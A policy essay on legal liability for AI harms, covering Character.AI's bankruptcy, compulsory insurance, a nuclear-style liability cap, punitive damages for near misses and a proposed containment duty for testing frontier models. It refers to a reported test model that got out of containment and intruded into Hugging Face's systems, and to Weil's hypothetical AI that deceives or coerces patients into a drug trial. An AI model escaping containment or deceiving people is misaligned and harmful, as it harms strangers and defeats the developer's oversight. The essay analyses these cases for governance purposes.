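Character.AI and Google agreed in January to settle five families' cases. In mid-October those settlements were neither final nor paid, according to F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German report that relies on Reuters. Bankruptcy generally halts private lawsuits against the debtor and attempts to collect from it. National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* explains that states can still seek orders against harmful conduct but may be unable to collect money judgments from the company's property. A court can also let a buyer take the assets free of many old claims, although the buyer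 remains liable for its own conduct.

The families must therefore seek compensation mainly from the sale proceeds, which they would share with other creditors, and from Google. On 2 December Character.ai announced the winning bids. A new company called Smirks and Pangs would pay $24.7 million in cash for the app and the business, and Disney would pay $20 million for a technology licence, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The sales still needed a judge's approval, and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gave 7 and 8 December as the hearing dates.

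Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that Disney had already hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and was expected to pay them $180 million over three years. That is about four times the cash from both sales. Creditors cannot seize a company's staff, so an AI company can lose much of its value before it pays anyone. The judge let the sale process go ahead but did not approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated.

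Users' families brought these claims, not third parties. The settlement amounts are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the families will lose. The families are also fortunate to have Google as a second defendant. A third party harmed by a small developer without a wealthy partner could seek compensation only through the developer's bankruptcy.

### Compulsory insurance

Most countries require drivers to carry insurance because many drivers could not pay for a serious accident. A similar law for AI would bar a developer from running or releasing a dangerous model until an insurer agreed to cover claims up to a set amount. The developer would then pay a premium in advance instead of hoping to avoid a ruinous judgment.

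Insurance could also correct a developer's optimism. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, because caution slows a company down. An insurer loses money if it shares that optimism. Weil suggests in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that a regulator could estimate the worst harm a model might do and require the developer to carry that much cover. The developer could deploy the model if an insurer would sell it that cover at a price it could afford.

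An insurance requirement that applied only on release would have missed the Hugging Face breach. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes insurance for training as well as deployment. That would cover more of the danger, but at the start of training nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. A workable law might require a modest policy before training and a larger one once tests reveal dangerous abilities, even if only the developer's own staff use the model. A regulator can easily see a release, but would need access to the company's records to enforce the rules on training and internal use.

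Premiums reward safety if they rise and fall with the risk. For a $10 billion policy with a 0.1% yearly chance of a full claim, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and charges that plus its costs and profit. If better containment halves the chance, the expected payment falls to $5 million and the premium should fall too. An insurer that cannot tell good containment from bad will charge careful and careless developers the same. Insurance would then weaken the incentive to take care, because the insurer pays for the accident. Insurers could inspect developers' containment to judge its quality, or require certification before providing cover.

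A harder problem is that insurers limit the size of policies. Weil told AXRP that the limit was then around $10 billion. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, noted that American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so such a policy would cover roughly 1,000 deaths. For a testing firm with $10 million in the bank, a $10 billion policy would multiply the money available to victims about a thousandfold. For the developer worth $100 billion, it would raise the total to $110 billion at most, against a harm of $1 trillion. Compulsory insurance therefore makes the most difference for small firms, including those to which a large developer might hand its riskiest tests.

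Some insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers refuse generative AI claims under general liability policies. Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began offering specialist policies in 2025 for businesses whose AI tools perform badly. These policies may help a shop whose chatbot gives customers wrong prices, but they were not designed for harm on the scale of a regional blackout.

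Insurers are wary partly because AI losses can be correlated. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the accidents are independent, as car crashes mostly are, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely see more than twenty. Suppose instead that all 1,000 customers use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that one flaw harms them all. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs $1 billion available for the bad year. Keeping that much capital idle is expensive, and adding more customers who use the same model would not reduce the risk.

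### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst accident a nuclear power station might cause. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it extended in 2024 until the end of 2065. The Act provides money in layers:

1. The operator of a large reactor site buys $500 million of private liability insurance.
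2. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of roughly $25 million. With about 95 reactors, this layer is worth nearly $16 billion.
3. Above the combined total of about $16 billion, the industry's liability stops, and Congress has promised to consider what further compensation the public needs.

The insurance also covers suppliers and others who turn out to be liable. In a serious accident, the operator gives up most of its defences, so victims can recover up to the limit without proving carelessness.

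Trout proposes a version for frontier AI. The developer alone would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance. It could still argue that a victim had wrongfully caused the loss or had failed to limit it. Because no other company would be liable, insurers would not have to cover the same accident under several policies, so they could offer more cover for each accident.

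The cap conflicts with full liability by definition, but it doesn't necessarily reduce what a developer pays, because bankruptcy already limits liability to what the company owns. The table uses the earlier example of a developer worth $100 billion with a 0.1% risk of a $1 trillion harm, and assumes that money is available to pay damages up to each cap.

| Rule | Available to victims | Expected cost to developer or insurers | Left uncompensated |
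|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no insurance | $100bn | $100m | $900bn |
| $16bn cap | $16bn | $16m | $984bn |
| $200bn cap, fully insured | $200bn | $200m | $800bn |
| Full liability | $1tn | $1bn | $0 |

A $200 billion cap with insurance would double both the developer's expected cost and the amount victims receive. A cap the size of the nuclear industry's would cut both by 84%, because it is lower than what the developer could have paid. Trout therefore wants the cap set well above what the developer is expected to be able to pay. The cap would need regular revision, since one set above a small developer's means could fall below them as the developer grew.

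Trout also argues that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful and would just make them do less. He gives no data for this, and doing less may be desirable. Shavell's work on activity levels suggests that a developer should sometimes hold back a model whose remaining danger outweighs its benefits, and a cap makes that less likely. The case for a cap is stronger if the alternative is no insurance at all, which may well be true for losses this large.

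Trout proposes that the government insure the risks that private insurers cannot, so taxpayers would bear part of the risk of losses above the cap, ideally in return for a fee. Without that insurance, victims would bear those losses. A cap is at least better for them than the bills that would exempt developers from all liability for catastrophes if they met certain conditions.

Trout also hopes that insurers would act as regulators. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer of cover, sends engineers to inspect the plants and shares their recommendations with the operators. A separate mutual insurer, owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility's chief executive and chief operating officer ignored the institute's warnings, the institute showed those warnings to the board and the federal regulator, which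 led to both executives' dismissal.

Weil reads the same history differently. He told AXRP that nuclear liability isn't really meant to change incentives, and that the United States relies mostly on heavy regulation of the plants. The insurers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspect the same reactors, so their effects are hard to separate. Nuclear inspectors also know a great deal about what makes a reactor safe. An AI insurer could check who has access to the weights or whether a test machine can reach the internet, but it would have much more trouble telling whether a model is aligned.

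### Making rivals pay the excess

The second nuclear layer makes every operator pay for one operator's accident. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes something similar for AI, though it is modeled on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the harm, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest in proportion to how risky each was.

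Suppose five developers are worth $100 billion each, and one of them takes a 0.1% risk of causing a $1 trillion disaster. If the disaster happened, that developer would pay $100 billion and its rivals up to $400 billion. Victims would be at least $500 billion short, and all five companies might be bankrupt. But the expected cost of the risk to the industry would rise from $100 million to up to $500 million.

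The rivals would bear $400 million of that, which gives them a reason to intervene. The risky developer would save only $100 million by adopting the $300 million precaution, so it wouldn't pay for it alone. If its rivals contributed $250 million, they would still be $150 million better off, and the developer would spend the remaining $50 million to save $100 million. Friedman expects rivals to share safety tools, agree on common practices, commission outside audits and perhaps form a mutual insurer. He would add an exemption from competition law to remove any doubt that such cooperation is legal.

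A developer may take more risks if its rivals must pay for its mistakes. Friedman's simplest answer is that rivals pay nothing until the responsible company has run out of money. But he is uneasy about this rule because it could destroy a company that was close to an important safety discovery, or let a less scrupulous competitor buy its assets. He mentions two alternatives. Rivals could start paying at a fixed dollar threshold, or their payments could be treated as loans that the responsible company must repay.

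I find his formula for dividing the cost less convincing. He suggests measuring riskiness by factors such as computing power, the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) and revenue from AI. These are easy to check, but they measure size, so a large developer with excellent containment would owe more than a small, reckless one, and improving its containment would not reduce its share. The formula needs some measure of safety, but whoever applies it would then face the insurer's problem of telling good practice from bad.

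Rivals also have drawbacks as supervisors. They understand the technology, but each developer guards its secrets from the others, and established companies could use joint safety rules to keep newcomers out. An American statute might not reach a foreign developer. As Friedman points out, the scheme also depends on ordinary liability law working properly. If victims can't prove negligence, there is no unpaid judgment for the rivals to share.

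### Punitive damages and the chance of escaping liability

Insurance, caps and shared liability are meant to provide more money after a catastrophe. Punitive damages can instead make a developer pay for its risk before one happens. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell developed a rule for setting these damages when those who cause harm often escape liability.

Let H be the harm and q the probability that the defendant will be held liable for it. If the court awards total damages of D, the defendant expects to pay q × D. For this to equal the harm,

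q × D = H, so D = H ÷ q

Suppose a model causes $10 million of harm, but the victim has only a 25% chance of tracing it to the developer and winning. With ordinary damages, the developer expects to pay $2.5 million. The rule sets total damages at $10 million ÷ 0.25, or $40 million. Of this, $10 million compensates the victim and $30 million is punitive. The developer then expects to pay 25% of $40 million, which is the full $10 million.

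The rule applies regardless of how blameworthy the defendant was, but American law normally allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil told AXRP that courts had not followed Polinsky and Shavell, and guessed that many judges see punitive damages as expressing society's disapproval. On that view, it's wrong to punish a company that was merely careless, let alone one that was careful but strictly liable.

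The rule also fails for the largest disasters. If an accident destroys the courts or kills everybody, q is zero and no award is large enough.

### Weil's formula for catastrophes that did not happen

Weil would charge the developer when its model causes a limited harm that could have been much worse. His example is an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. This shows that the system is misaligned, and its developer could not have been sure beforehand that the misalignment would do so little harm.

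In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, each victim's punitive award is

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> ÷ C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> ÷ E<sub>A</sub>)

- S is the punitive award to this victim.
- N is the expected harm for which nobody could practically collect compensation.
- C<sub>P</sub> is this victim's ordinary damages, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total compensable harm the developer's conduct could be expected to cause.
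- E<sub>P</sub> measures how closely this victim's injury is connected with the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, it is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- E<sub>A</sub> is the average of that measure across all the compensable harm.

In the running example, N is the $900 million that the developer does not face. Suppose the developer's model is certain to cause $10 million of smaller harm, split equally between two victims. The model deceives one victim into joining a dangerous trial, and E<sub>P</sub> for that harm is 1. It miscalculates a dose for the other, and E<sub>P</sub> for that harm is 0.2 because fixing the model's arithmetic would do little to prevent a catastrophe. The average E<sub>P</sub> is 0.6.

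The deceived patient receives $900 million × ½ × (1 ÷ 0.6), or $750 million, in punitive damages, on top of $5 million in ordinary damages. The other patient receives $150 million in punitive damages. The punitive awards total $900 million, so the developer now pays for the whole risk.

Punitive damages fix the developer's incentive, but if the catastrophe later happens, its victims still can't collect. In the meantime, two patients have received very large awards. Weil (2024) suggests diverting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

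Courts also normally award punitive damages only when an ordinary claim succeeds. The July breach is the sort of near miss Weil has in mind, but if the economic loss rule prevented Hugging Face from recovering ordinary damages, Hugging Face would get no punitive damages either.

### The constitutional limits

The US Supreme Court treats an excessive punitive award as a breach of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal treatment. In BMW v. Gore (1996), it told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio between the punitive award and the harm, and the civil penalties for similar conduct. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable.

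The $30 million award in the Polinsky-Shavell example has a ratio of three to one, so it would probably survive that test. Weil's awards have ratios of 150 to one and 30 to one. He could cite TXO Production v. Alliance Resources (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm.

Philip Morris v. Williams (2007) makes that argument difficult. The Court explained that the potential harm it had considered in earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff, and it barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for injuring people who are not in the case. The deceived patient can argue that a catastrophe might have killed her too, but her share of a $1 trillion harm is tiny. The decision could also limit the Polinsky-Shavell rule when the "missing" 75% consists of other victims who never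 sued.

Weil accepts that courts are unlikely to adopt his proposal on their own. He thinks a state legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, and that a statute would address much of the constitutional concern by warning developers what they might have to pay. I doubt a warning would be enough, since the Court in Williams also objected that a defendant can't defend itself against claims about people who are not part of the lawsuit. A legislature might do better to have the state collect a charge for the unrealised risk after a near miss, although the constitutional ban on excessive fines could then apply. Weil also concedes that legislatures almost never pass tort reforms that make suing easier.

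If a court upheld a punitive award under Weil's formula, the developer might have to pay it without insurance. California and New York do not let insurers cover punitive damages, so a state that wanted both compulsory insurance and Weil's formula would have to decide how to reconcile them.

### Estimating a risk that did not materialise

A jury cannot observe N the way it can look at hospital bills, so Weil suggests using model evaluations to examine particular routes to catastrophe. Some evaluations would estimate the chance that the model can follow a route, and others the chance that it would if it could. If those chances are 1% and 10%, the combined risk is 0.1%. Adding up the expected harm from every route tested gives a minimum, since testers will have missed some routes.

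Small disagreements about the risk greatly change the award. If the developer's expert puts the risk at 0.01% and the victim's expert puts it at 1%, N ranges from $90 million to $9 billion. Weil replies that juries need only be right on average, because developers decide how careful to be based on the damages they expect. Juries already put figures on pain and suffering. He adds that they would only have to estimate how dangerous a reasonable developer should have thought this model was when training or deploying it, not the danger of AI in general. The model's later, limited failure should not change that estimate much.

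The reply works if the errors are random, but it would be hard to tell whether they were. A jury that overestimates the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe by a factor of a hundred may never find out, whereas a car insurer that overestimates accidents soon sees fewer claims than it predicted. Weil's best answer is that regulation requires even more knowledge, since a regulator must know both how large the risk is and what to do about it.

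Ramakrishnan argues that liability in general also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. An internal test that finds a route to catastrophe would become evidence for a larger N. Weil's formula counts what the developer should have known as well as what it knew, so skipping the test should not reduce the award. But without the test, the victim would find it much harder to prove what the developer should have known.

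The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a simpler formula that would leave juries less discretion. It increases punitive damages for each item the incident matches on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil objects that the items are often matters of degree and that counting them equally is arbitrary. He would accept a rougher formula in a statute if its inputs were easier to estimate and it tracked the real risk well, but he doesn't think anyone has one yet.

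### Would developers suppress the warnings?

A developer that expects to pay heavily after a small incident might prevent such incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it could stop its clinical-trial system from contacting patients without reducing the system's tendency to deceive people. The developer would then avoid the punitive damages, but nobody else would get the warning that a small incident provides. Weil says he worries about this too.

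His main reply is that the formula ties punitive damages to N. Measures that reduce only the small harms would lower the developer's ordinary damages but not its punitive damages, unless they eliminated the small harms completely. Whether this works depends on how juries calculate C<sub>T</sub>.

Suppose one $10 million incident, closely connected with the catastrophic risk, has a 10% chance of happening. The total harm expected in advance is $1 million. If the incident happens, C<sub>P</sub> ÷ C<sub>T</sub> is ten, and the punitive award is ten times $900 million, or $9 billion. The developer expects to pay 10% of that, which is $900 million. If it suppresses incidents until the chance is 5%, the award doubles to $18 billion and the expected payment stays the same.

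But Weil also says that C<sub>T</sub> should be easy to estimate because it is the harm the system actually did. On that approach, C<sub>T</sub> would be $10 million and the award would be $900 million, however unlikely the incident was. The developer would expect to pay $90 million if the chance of an incident were 10% and $45 million if it were 5%, so it would gain from suppression. To prevent this, the jury must also estimate how likely the incident was in advance, which is much harder than measuring the harm done.

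Even the correct calculation stops working when warnings are very rare. If the chance of an incident is below 0.9%, the award needed to charge for a $900 million risk exceeds the developer's entire $100 billion in assets, so the developer is again judgment-proof.

Weil answers that the system doesn't need many incidents. If developers believe that a near miss will probably come before a catastrophe, the prospect of punitive damages can make them careful even if no court ever awards any. Compulsory insurance would help with developers who expect no near miss, because deterrence would then fail only if the insurer expected none either. He accepts that some kinds of catastrophe may have no smaller version, and that governments would need other policies to prevent those.

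## The duty to contain a model before and during testing

Governments can also act before anyone is harmed, by imposing a containment duty, a legal duty to keep a model within set limits. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits described the July breach as "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", according to the opinion blog AI Central. Few laws written for AI cover such a failure, because most apply only once a developer releases a model.

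### What the duty would require

A containment duty would state what a developer must achieve and leave the methods to its engineers. Before a test, the developer would have to limit the networks, accounts and tools the model can reach. It would also have to record why it was reducing any safeguard and what would protect other people instead. During the test, it would have to monitor the model, keep records and be able to stop every running copy. If the model got out, the developer would have to warn anyone whose systems it might have entered.

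Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already have similar duties. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the federal government before it can hold agents such as the Ebola virus, and federal inspectors visit it.

| Duty | Pathogen laboratory | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Limit reach | Work in rooms built for the agent's level of danger | Connect the model only to what the test needs |
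| Monitor | Check the containment equipment and who enters | Watch what the model does while the test runs |
| Be able to stop | Have a plan for closing and decontaminating the room | Halt every copy and cancel its credentials |
| Keep records | Keep inventories and entry logs for three years | Keep logs that a regulator or court can inspect |
| Justify extra risk | Get approval before, for example, making certain agents drug-resistant | Give written reasons for switching off filters |
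| Warn | Report a loss or release immediately | Tell the owners of affected systems |

The laboratory's duties depend on what it possesses, so they apply even if it never sells anything. A containment duty for AI could likewise begin when a developer trains or tests a sufficiently capable model, which would cover OpenAI's prototype.

The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory usually knows which virus it holds and how dangerous it is, whereas a developer tests a model partly to find out what it can do. Containment would therefore have to suit the abilities the model might plausibly have, and the developer could relax it as the results came in. A cyber test also needs stronger containment than the model's known abilities suggest, because the model's task is to look for ways into software.

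Containment rules do not guarantee compensation either. In Weller v. Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute (1966), English auctioneers claimed that a virus had escaped from a research institute, infected nearby cattle and forced the markets where they earned their living to close. The court held that the institute owed a duty of care to the owners of the cattle but not to the auctioneers, whose loss was purely economic. A containment statute for AI should specify whether victims can sue under it and whether they can recover cleanup costs.

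### Current law on internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. These developers must also send summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use to the state, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements.

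SB 53 imposes something closer to a duty to plan than a duty to contain. The developer writes the framework itself, so it risks more penalties by making a specific promise about network isolation than by making a vague one. The framework covers only catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. No known harm from the Hugging Face breach comes near those thresholds.

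The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that the Act presumes a model to be in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But these duties apply to models on the EU market, and the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. The duties could apply to GPT-5.6 Sol as a commercial model, but probably not to a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which calls for developers to manage risks throughout a model's life. The code helps them show that they comply with the Act, but it does not extend the Act to a model that never reaches the market.

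### What Congress might add

In September 2026 Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. Developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

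Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September because the parties had not agreed on a text. In November, Cruz said he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The duty of care is therefore still a proposal under negotiation.

AI Central objects that such a bill would not address how developers build and isolate their test environments. The objection is fair if the duty covers only product design, since a developer could argue that an internal prototype is not a product. But if the bill applied the duty to testing, auditors could ask for proof that a test machine had no route to the internet.

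The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's internal use of a model, as well as its development or deployment, if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The suspension power is useful only if officials learn of the danger in time. In July, OpenAI itself did not connect the attack with its own agents until a week after the attack ended.

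Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that it covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or prompting it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses. As drafted, the bill would probably not cover another breach like the one at Hugging Face.

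Two other proposals come closer to setting standards for containment. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Crowell & Moring attributes to Representative Josh Gottheimer, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for using AI agents securely, with several layers of protection. An earlier bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and develop containment protocols. Congress has not passed any of these bills.

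### What OpenAI and Anthropic have undertaken

In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and dropped its opposition to four California bills, AI Central reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having embedded outside evaluators. The evaluators might notice a badly isolated test, but the commitment does not limit what a model can reach.

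OpenAI has also proposed that safety cases come before frontier training runs. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The method comes from industries such as nuclear power, and Kierans and colleagues cite several attempts to adapt it to AI. Safety cases suit containment because the developer must state its assumptions. If a safety case for the July test had assumed that agents could not reach the internet, the sightings in late May would have shown this was false, and OpenAI would have struggled to justify continuing without a new case. The proposal is weaker if the developer alone decides whether its case is good enough.

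Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating a federal bill it had drafted among lawmakers. Under the bill, the government could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to agree, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). No other federal agency could independently stop a model's development or internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

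Anthropic has a direct interest in that limit. The government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wrote on X that the draft was "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

A company's public promise can have legal consequences even though it doesn't give a stranger a contract claim. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards, such as NIST's framework for managing AI risks, already matter in negligence cases. A claimant can also use a company's failure to follow its own rules as evidence of carelessness. In California, a large developer's promises become binding when it puts them in its SB 53 framework, although only the attorney general can seek the penalty for breaking them.

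### How breach helps a claim for negligence

Suppose a statute requires developers to stop a test as soon as the model reaches an outside network without permission, and one developer lets the test continue. A victim suing for negligence could use the violation to prove carelessness, without hiring experts to explain what a reasonable developer would have done. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat such a violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence. In California the violation creates a presumption of carelessness, which the developer can rebut by showing that it acted as a sensible person trying to obey the law would have.

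The victim must still show that the violation caused the harm and that the statute was meant to prevent harm of that kind. In the English case Gorris v. Scott (1874), a shipowner ignored a rule requiring pens for animals on deck, and the claimant's sheep went overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the claim failed because the rule was meant to stop disease from spreading. OpenAI could use the same argument if Hugging Face relied on SB 53 to recover its cleanup costs, because that statute is meant to prevent catastrophes. A containment statute should therefore list unauthorised access to other people's computers among the harms it is meant to prevent.

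The wording of the duty matters just as much. If developers must prevent every escape, any escape violates the duty, which brings negligence close to strict liability. If they need only take "reasonable steps", victims must prove what was reasonable, as they already must. Specific duties avoid both results. A court can easily decide whether a developer tested a hacking model with its filters off on a machine connected to the internet, or whether it stopped a test after a particular kind of alert.

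Compliance is evidence that a developer was careful, but it is rarely conclusive. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 decision in which a court found a tugboat's owner careless for not providing a working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none. A receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. Courts similarly treat statutory requirements as a minimum that a careful person may need to exceed.

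In the July incident, for example, OpenAI's staff did respond to the monitoring alert of 27 June, so they would have satisfied a rule that required them only to investigate alerts. A jury could still find that a careful developer would have stopped the test. If the statute required OpenAI to record its staff's reasons, the victim could also learn more easily what the staff knew.

### What the duty adds to strict liability

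Under strict liability, a developer owes the same compensation whether or not it complied with the containment duty. The duty still matters because it lets a regulator act before anyone is harmed. A court could order a developer to disconnect a poorly isolated test before the model enters anyone else's computers.

Fines could also apply where nobody can prove a loss. If a containment duty carried the FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty, and a court found one continuous violation from the alert on 27 June to the end of the attack on 13 July, the fine could reach $17 million. Hugging Face would still need to bring its own claim for compensation.

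The duty would also help divide damages between two liable companies. If an outside tester violated the statute by leaving a connection open while the developer met all its obligations, a court could make the tester pay a larger share through contribution.

Insurers could charge more to developers that do not comply with the containment duty. They might also refuse to pay after a violation, but that would leave victims without compensation. A statute could instead require the insurer to pay the victim and let it recover the money from the developer. Knowingly ignoring a containment duty would also be good evidence of recklessness, which a victim normally has to prove to get punitive damages.

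### Why have a rule before anyone is harmed?

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible can pay, how likely victims are to sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Developers know their models better than regulators do, so it usually makes sense to hold developers liable for harm and let them choose the precautions. Their knowledge advantage is smaller for basic containment, because an inspector can check whether a test machine has an internet connection without understanding the model. The Irregular tests also suggest that the companies involved did not always know whether the test machines were connected.

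The case for regulation is stronger when the harm could exceed the developer's assets, as in a regional blackout, because the developer could not pay full damages. Ability to pay matters less for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, since OpenAI could easily pay the damages.

The chance that a developer will escape liability favours regulation even for smaller harms. Suppose a $1 million isolation measure would remove a 1% chance of causing strangers $200 million of harm. The measure is worth buying, since it prevents $2 million of expected harm. But if victims have only a 25% chance of tracing the developer and winning, the developer expects to save just $500,000 in damages and will skip the measure even under strict liability. That 25% may be too high for harm caused during a test, since the two organisations that Anthropic had reached about its models' intrusions had not noticed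 them.

Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after harm, while a regulator must also supervise developers that never hurt anyone. The difference is smaller for frontier AI because there are few developers to supervise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. Supervising every firm that fine-tunes a model would cost far more.

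These factors support a short list of containment rules for the largest developers and their testers, with liability covering everything else. Shavell also favours combining rules with liability, but argues that compliance should not automatically excuse a defendant, because developers would then have no reason to do more than the rules require. He also doesn't think every violation should count as negligence, since a precaution that makes sense for most firms may be wasteful for an unusual one.

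### Filling the gaps or taking the lead

In their 2024 article, van der Merwe and colleagues treat tort law as important but secondary to regulation, which they would choose if they could have only one. Liability can fill the gap until the United States has proper regulation, and afterwards it can add to the cost of breaking the rules. They think liability adapts to new technology more easily than regulation does, and that lobbyists may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency.

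They doubt that it can be the main safeguard, however. Most claims settle without producing a precedent, and the rest can take years. Harms such as election interference may be serious without giving any individual a claim. They suggest that a legislature could require developers to investigate and document risks, and treat doing so as evidence of care, so that negligence law doesn't discourage them from looking.

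Weil replied that liability should be the main tool of AI governance, with other measures filling its gaps. Governments can tax carbon emissions because each tonne does roughly the same damage, but they cannot easily measure the danger created by each decision in an AI laboratory. Harm from AI should be easier to trace to a particular company than harm from emissions, so he would make that company pay for it.

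Weil also thinks regulators would be worse than developers at choosing precautions, making some rules too strict and others too lax. Rules work well for established practices, but developers that expected to pay for harm would probably adopt those practices anyway. Unlike AI regulators, he argues, nuclear regulators know which rules would make their technology safe.

The two sides are closer on containment than on AI safety as a whole. Weil's argument is most convincing for alignment, where nobody can write down the correct method, and less convincing for disconnecting a test machine, which is an established practice. The open connection in the Irregular tests shows that companies do not always follow such practices. But it does not refute Weil, because none of those companies faced the strict liability he recommends. He also accepts some direct regulation. For example, he thinks security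 rules and government help may be justified because a laboratory may be unable to defend its models against a foreign government's hackers.

Ramakrishnan, who still prefers negligence, went further in 2026 than in the joint article, concluding that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse" because society depends on developers to discover the risks that liability gives them reason to ignore. He considers prior regulation urgent, with a government body or neutral experts ensuring that developers investigate. Under strict liability, developers would have less to fear from creating evidence of their own carelessness, but they would still have reason to hide evidence that their model caused the harm.

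### Keeping a minimum from becoming a maximum

A containment rule could make developers less careful if judges and juries treated compliance as enough to show reasonable care. The risk grows as the rule ages. A requirement written for models that could not find unknown software flaws might still seem adequate long after models had learned to exploit them.

Legislators can make the problem worse by adding a safe harbour. OpenAI supports an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Under the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer could meet its safety and transparency requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026,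 and the Senate referred it to its Assignments Committee.

van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even a conditional shield gives companies less reason to exceed the standard and could freeze safety practices while the field is still young. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability without a blanket safe harbour as the backstop for other duties. In the framework it examined, government evaluators cannot block a release, and the developer can go ahead if they miss their deadline. A developer with no liability to fear would have little reason to wait for them.

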